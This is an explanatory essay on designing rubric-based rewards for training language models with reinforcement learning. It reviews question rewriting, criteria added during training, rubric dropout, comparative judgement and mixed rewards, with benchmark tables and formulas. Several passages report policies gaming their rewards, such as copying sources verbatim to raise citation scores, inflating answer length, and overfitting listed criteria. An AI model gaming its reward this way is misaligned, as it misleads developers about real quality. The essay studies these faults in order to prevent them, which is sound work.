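Some questions are too open for any list of criteria to cover. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrite the questions and the rubrics together. Four strong models answer each question, and the method extracts key points from their answers. A model then writes a realistic case whose answer depends on one or two of those points. The criteria come from comparing a strong model's answer with the policy's. Training uses only cases on which the policy's pass rate is between 20 and 50 per cent.

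One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. The version of the question rewritten without key points was about the limit in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sample answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. The version rewritten with key points described an Olympic powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL, and ten of its 13 criteria distinguished between the sample answers.

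The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter policy on 8,000 rewritten questions. Its score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard rose from 71.0 to 76.5, while training with rubrics for the original questions lowered it to 68.6. The policy trained on the rewritten questions also improved from 64.5 to 68.8 on MuSR, a reasoning test with fixed answers, so its gains were not limited to tests scored by a judge. Its score for following exact formatting instructions fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

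Rewriting vague messages can also remove part of the construct. "My baby has a fever" would probably become a case that states the baby's age, temperature and symptoms, so the policy would not need to ask for them. Developers who use this method should keep some of the original vague messages in training, with criteria for how the policy should handle them.

### Adding criteria during training

A policy may develop faults during training that nobody foresaw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that updates the rubric at every training step. For each prompt, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a comparison model (either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step). OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair and writes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.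 The method then removes duplicates and adds about eight new criteria to the rubric before the grader scores the answers. One new criterion rewarded an answer for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration", a fault that the fever rubric didn't cover.

The table compares policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns use human-written criteria for new prompts, without any of the added criteria. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

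| Training reward | General criteria met | Expert science criteria met | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score from a language model | 58.8 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human rubric plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Human rubric plus criteria from pairs (previous-step policy) | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

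Extra criteria drawn from single answers did nearly as well on human-written criteria as those drawn from comparing pairs of answers, so most of the gain there came from simply having extra criteria. Comparing pairs had a larger advantage on AlpacaEval, but correcting for length reduces it from 6.9 points to 1.0.

Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits, then

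$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\sum_{i \in I} |w_i|$$

Here $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ are the policy updates that true quality and the rubric would produce, $I$ is the set of omitted criteria, and the square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding an omitted criterion lowers the limit by an amount proportional to its weight, but adding an irrelevant one doesn't lower it and introduces an error that the formula doesn't include. The formula also treats quality as a sum of points, which is wrong if one dangerous error can ruin an answer.

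The instructions to o3-mini require each new criterion to describe something in one of the two answers. If none of the compared answers includes a question about the baby's age, the comparisons won't reveal that the rubric lacks a criterion for it. When training may have removed a good behavior, the untrained policy is therefore the safer comparison model, because its answers may still include that behavior.

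*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that searches the web and writes research reports. Each rubric starts with permanent criteria based on a web search. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the agent's answers and search results, then adds criteria that reward useful new information or penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores. To limit the cost, the system keeps only the added criteria that best separate the current answers, so it can drop a rule that every answer currently obeys.

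Updating the rubrics raised the average over three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with the initial criteria alone, and the gap widened as training continued. In a shorter experiment, a policy trained on criteria that a model wrote without web search fell from 37.5 to 34.8 on HealthBench, while one trained on search-based criteria reached 37.9. The final training run, including the searches, took 27,000 GPU-hours.

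Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not always come with better benchmark results. Changing the rubric during training also makes rewards harder to compare, since a score of 0.6 at step 100 and at step 500 may refer to different criteria. A developer who updates the rubric therefore needs a fixed set of held-out criteria to measure progress.

### Hiding criteria at random

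In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step and calculate the reward from the rest. They score all answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then earns points less reliably.

GPT-4o-mini graded the training answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy every 20 steps on benchmarks with different criteria. The table gives Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

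| Share of criteria hidden | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. Stopping the science run without dropout at its best point would have given a policy scoring 67.5, well above the late scores with dropout. Hiding about 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave a late score of 27.7, slightly worse than hiding none.

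The arithmetic shows why dropout can't fill a gap. Suppose it hides each criterion with probability $f$. Let $m_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ stays and 0 if it doesn't, and let $d_k$ be how far an answer's verdict on that criterion is above the group average. Averaged over all possible subsets, the answer's advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k m_k w_k d_k\Big] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k d_k$$

On average, dropout shrinks every listed criterion's contribution to the reward by the same factor, which GRPO's rescaling of rewards largely cancels. The remaining effect is random variation, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. A quality without a criterion has no term in the reward sum, whatever the value of $f$. Dropout may slow the loss of such a quality by making the policy exploit the listed criteria less, but it never rewards the missing quality.

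Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria all ask for clear organisation, hiding each with a probability of one half removes all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried hiding similar criteria together, which raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But they ran nearly every setting only once. In the one setting they repeated, two runs with ordinary dropout scored 23.1 and 26.2, a 3.1-point difference that exceeds any of those gains. Trying dropout requires no extra grader requests.

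### Comparing answers without a rubric

Comparative judgement replaces the rubric altogether. Experts see two pieces of work and say which is better, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a score for each piece. The usual model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two scores. A piece that scores one point higher should win 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88 per cent.

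*Measuring Conceptual Understanding Using Comparative Judgement* (Bisson, Gilmore, Inglis and Jones, 2016) applied comparative judgement to conceptual understanding, which is hard to reduce to a checklist. The method is broad because judges can respond to anything they notice. A clinician can prefer the answer with the clearer warning even if no criterion mentions clarity. But the resulting score doesn't show why an answer lost, and experts who share a dislike of informal language would add irrelevant variance that the score doesn't reveal. Asking judges for their reasons in a sample of cases recovers some of this information.

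Preference-based reward models use the same formula as comparative judgement, but a neural network predicts the scores from the text, so they can score answers that nobody has compared. Comparative judgement needs experts to compare every answer with others. Giving each of 100 answers 20 comparisons takes 1,000 judgements, which is practical for an audit but not for scoring every answer in training.

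Reward models learn patterns, some of which are shortcuts. In their QUBRIC study, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with a reward model, and its answers grew so long that they exceeded the benchmarks' limits. The policy's score on hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8. A length penalty raised it to 71.4, still below the 76.5 that QUBRIC reached. Reward models also need a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues' *Chasing the Tail* reports that adding 5,000 answers from stronger models did not make a reward model more useful for training, and that successful projects have used up to 20 million examples.

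### Mixing an overall verdict with a rubric

A compromise is to give the rubric a share $\lambda$ of the reward and an overall verdict the rest:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{rubric}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{overall}}$$

Suppose a long answer scores 0.8 on the rubric but 0.3 on the judge's overall verdict because its urgent advice is hard to find, while a shorter answer scores 0.7 on both. If the final score is a weighted average of the two, the shorter answer wins only when the overall verdict has more than 20 per cent of the weight. The developer can still see the verdict on each criterion, but the overall verdict remains unexplained and can introduce the judge's biases.

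There is little direct evidence for this mixture. Rezaei and colleagues found that an overall score alone trained a worse policy than a human-written rubric, but they didn't combine the two. QUBRIC is a partial test because it can add general criteria, such as safety and factual accuracy, to those written for each question. In a shopping assistant, adding them barely changed a judge's overall helpfulness rating (67.8 compared with 67.6), but it largely eliminated duplicate recommendations and made-up product numbers. This supports adding something broad to catch common faults, although a general checklist can be incomplete too. A proper test would be to train separate policies on the rubric, the overall verdict and the mixture, then have experts compare the answers without having seen any of the scores.

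A rater's overall preferences can also set the rubric's weights. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), each choice between two answers rules out the weights that would have ranked them the other way. No weights remain if, for example, a clinician prefers an answer that meets only the first of two criteria to one that meets only the second, then makes the opposite choice in another pair. The clinician may have been inconsistent, but the rubric may also lack a criterion or need a rule other than a weighted sum to combine its criteria. The study found that weights chosen this way still need a separate check against the rater's other judgements.

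### Checking that a repair worked

Testing a repaired rubric only on its added criteria cannot show whether the answers have improved overall. Suppose a developer adds "puts urgent advice first", and the share of answers that meet it rises from 20 to 90 per cent. The policy has learned the criterion, but its answers may now omit how much medicine to give. The developer needs evidence that was not used in the repair, such as criteria from another author or experts' comparisons of answers from before and after the repair.

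| Fault | Repair | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The grader credits criteria that answers don't meet | Split compound criteria, or extract values for a program to check | False credit falls on new answers marked by experts |
| The grader's verdicts change from run to run | Grade repeatedly and leave out unstable criteria | Agreement with experts rises as well as consistency |
| Minor points outweigh a decisive failure | Regroup the criteria or add failure clauses | Experts agree with the new ranking of the same answers |
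| The draft rubric lacks a criterion | RubricArmor, or comparisons between excellent answers | A different model's attacks fail, and held-out criteria improve |
| The policy develops a new fault | Add criteria from comparisons with the untrained policy | A fixed set of held-out criteria improves at later checkpoints |
| The question is too open to grade | Rewrite it with its rubric, as in QUBRIC | The policy also improves on the original questions and still asks for missing facts |
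| The policy overfits the listed criteria | Stop earlier or use dropout | The policy beats the best earlier checkpoint under a second grader |
| Experts can't put the quality into words | Use comparative judgement, or add an overall verdict to the reward | Other experts prefer the new answers at similar lengths |
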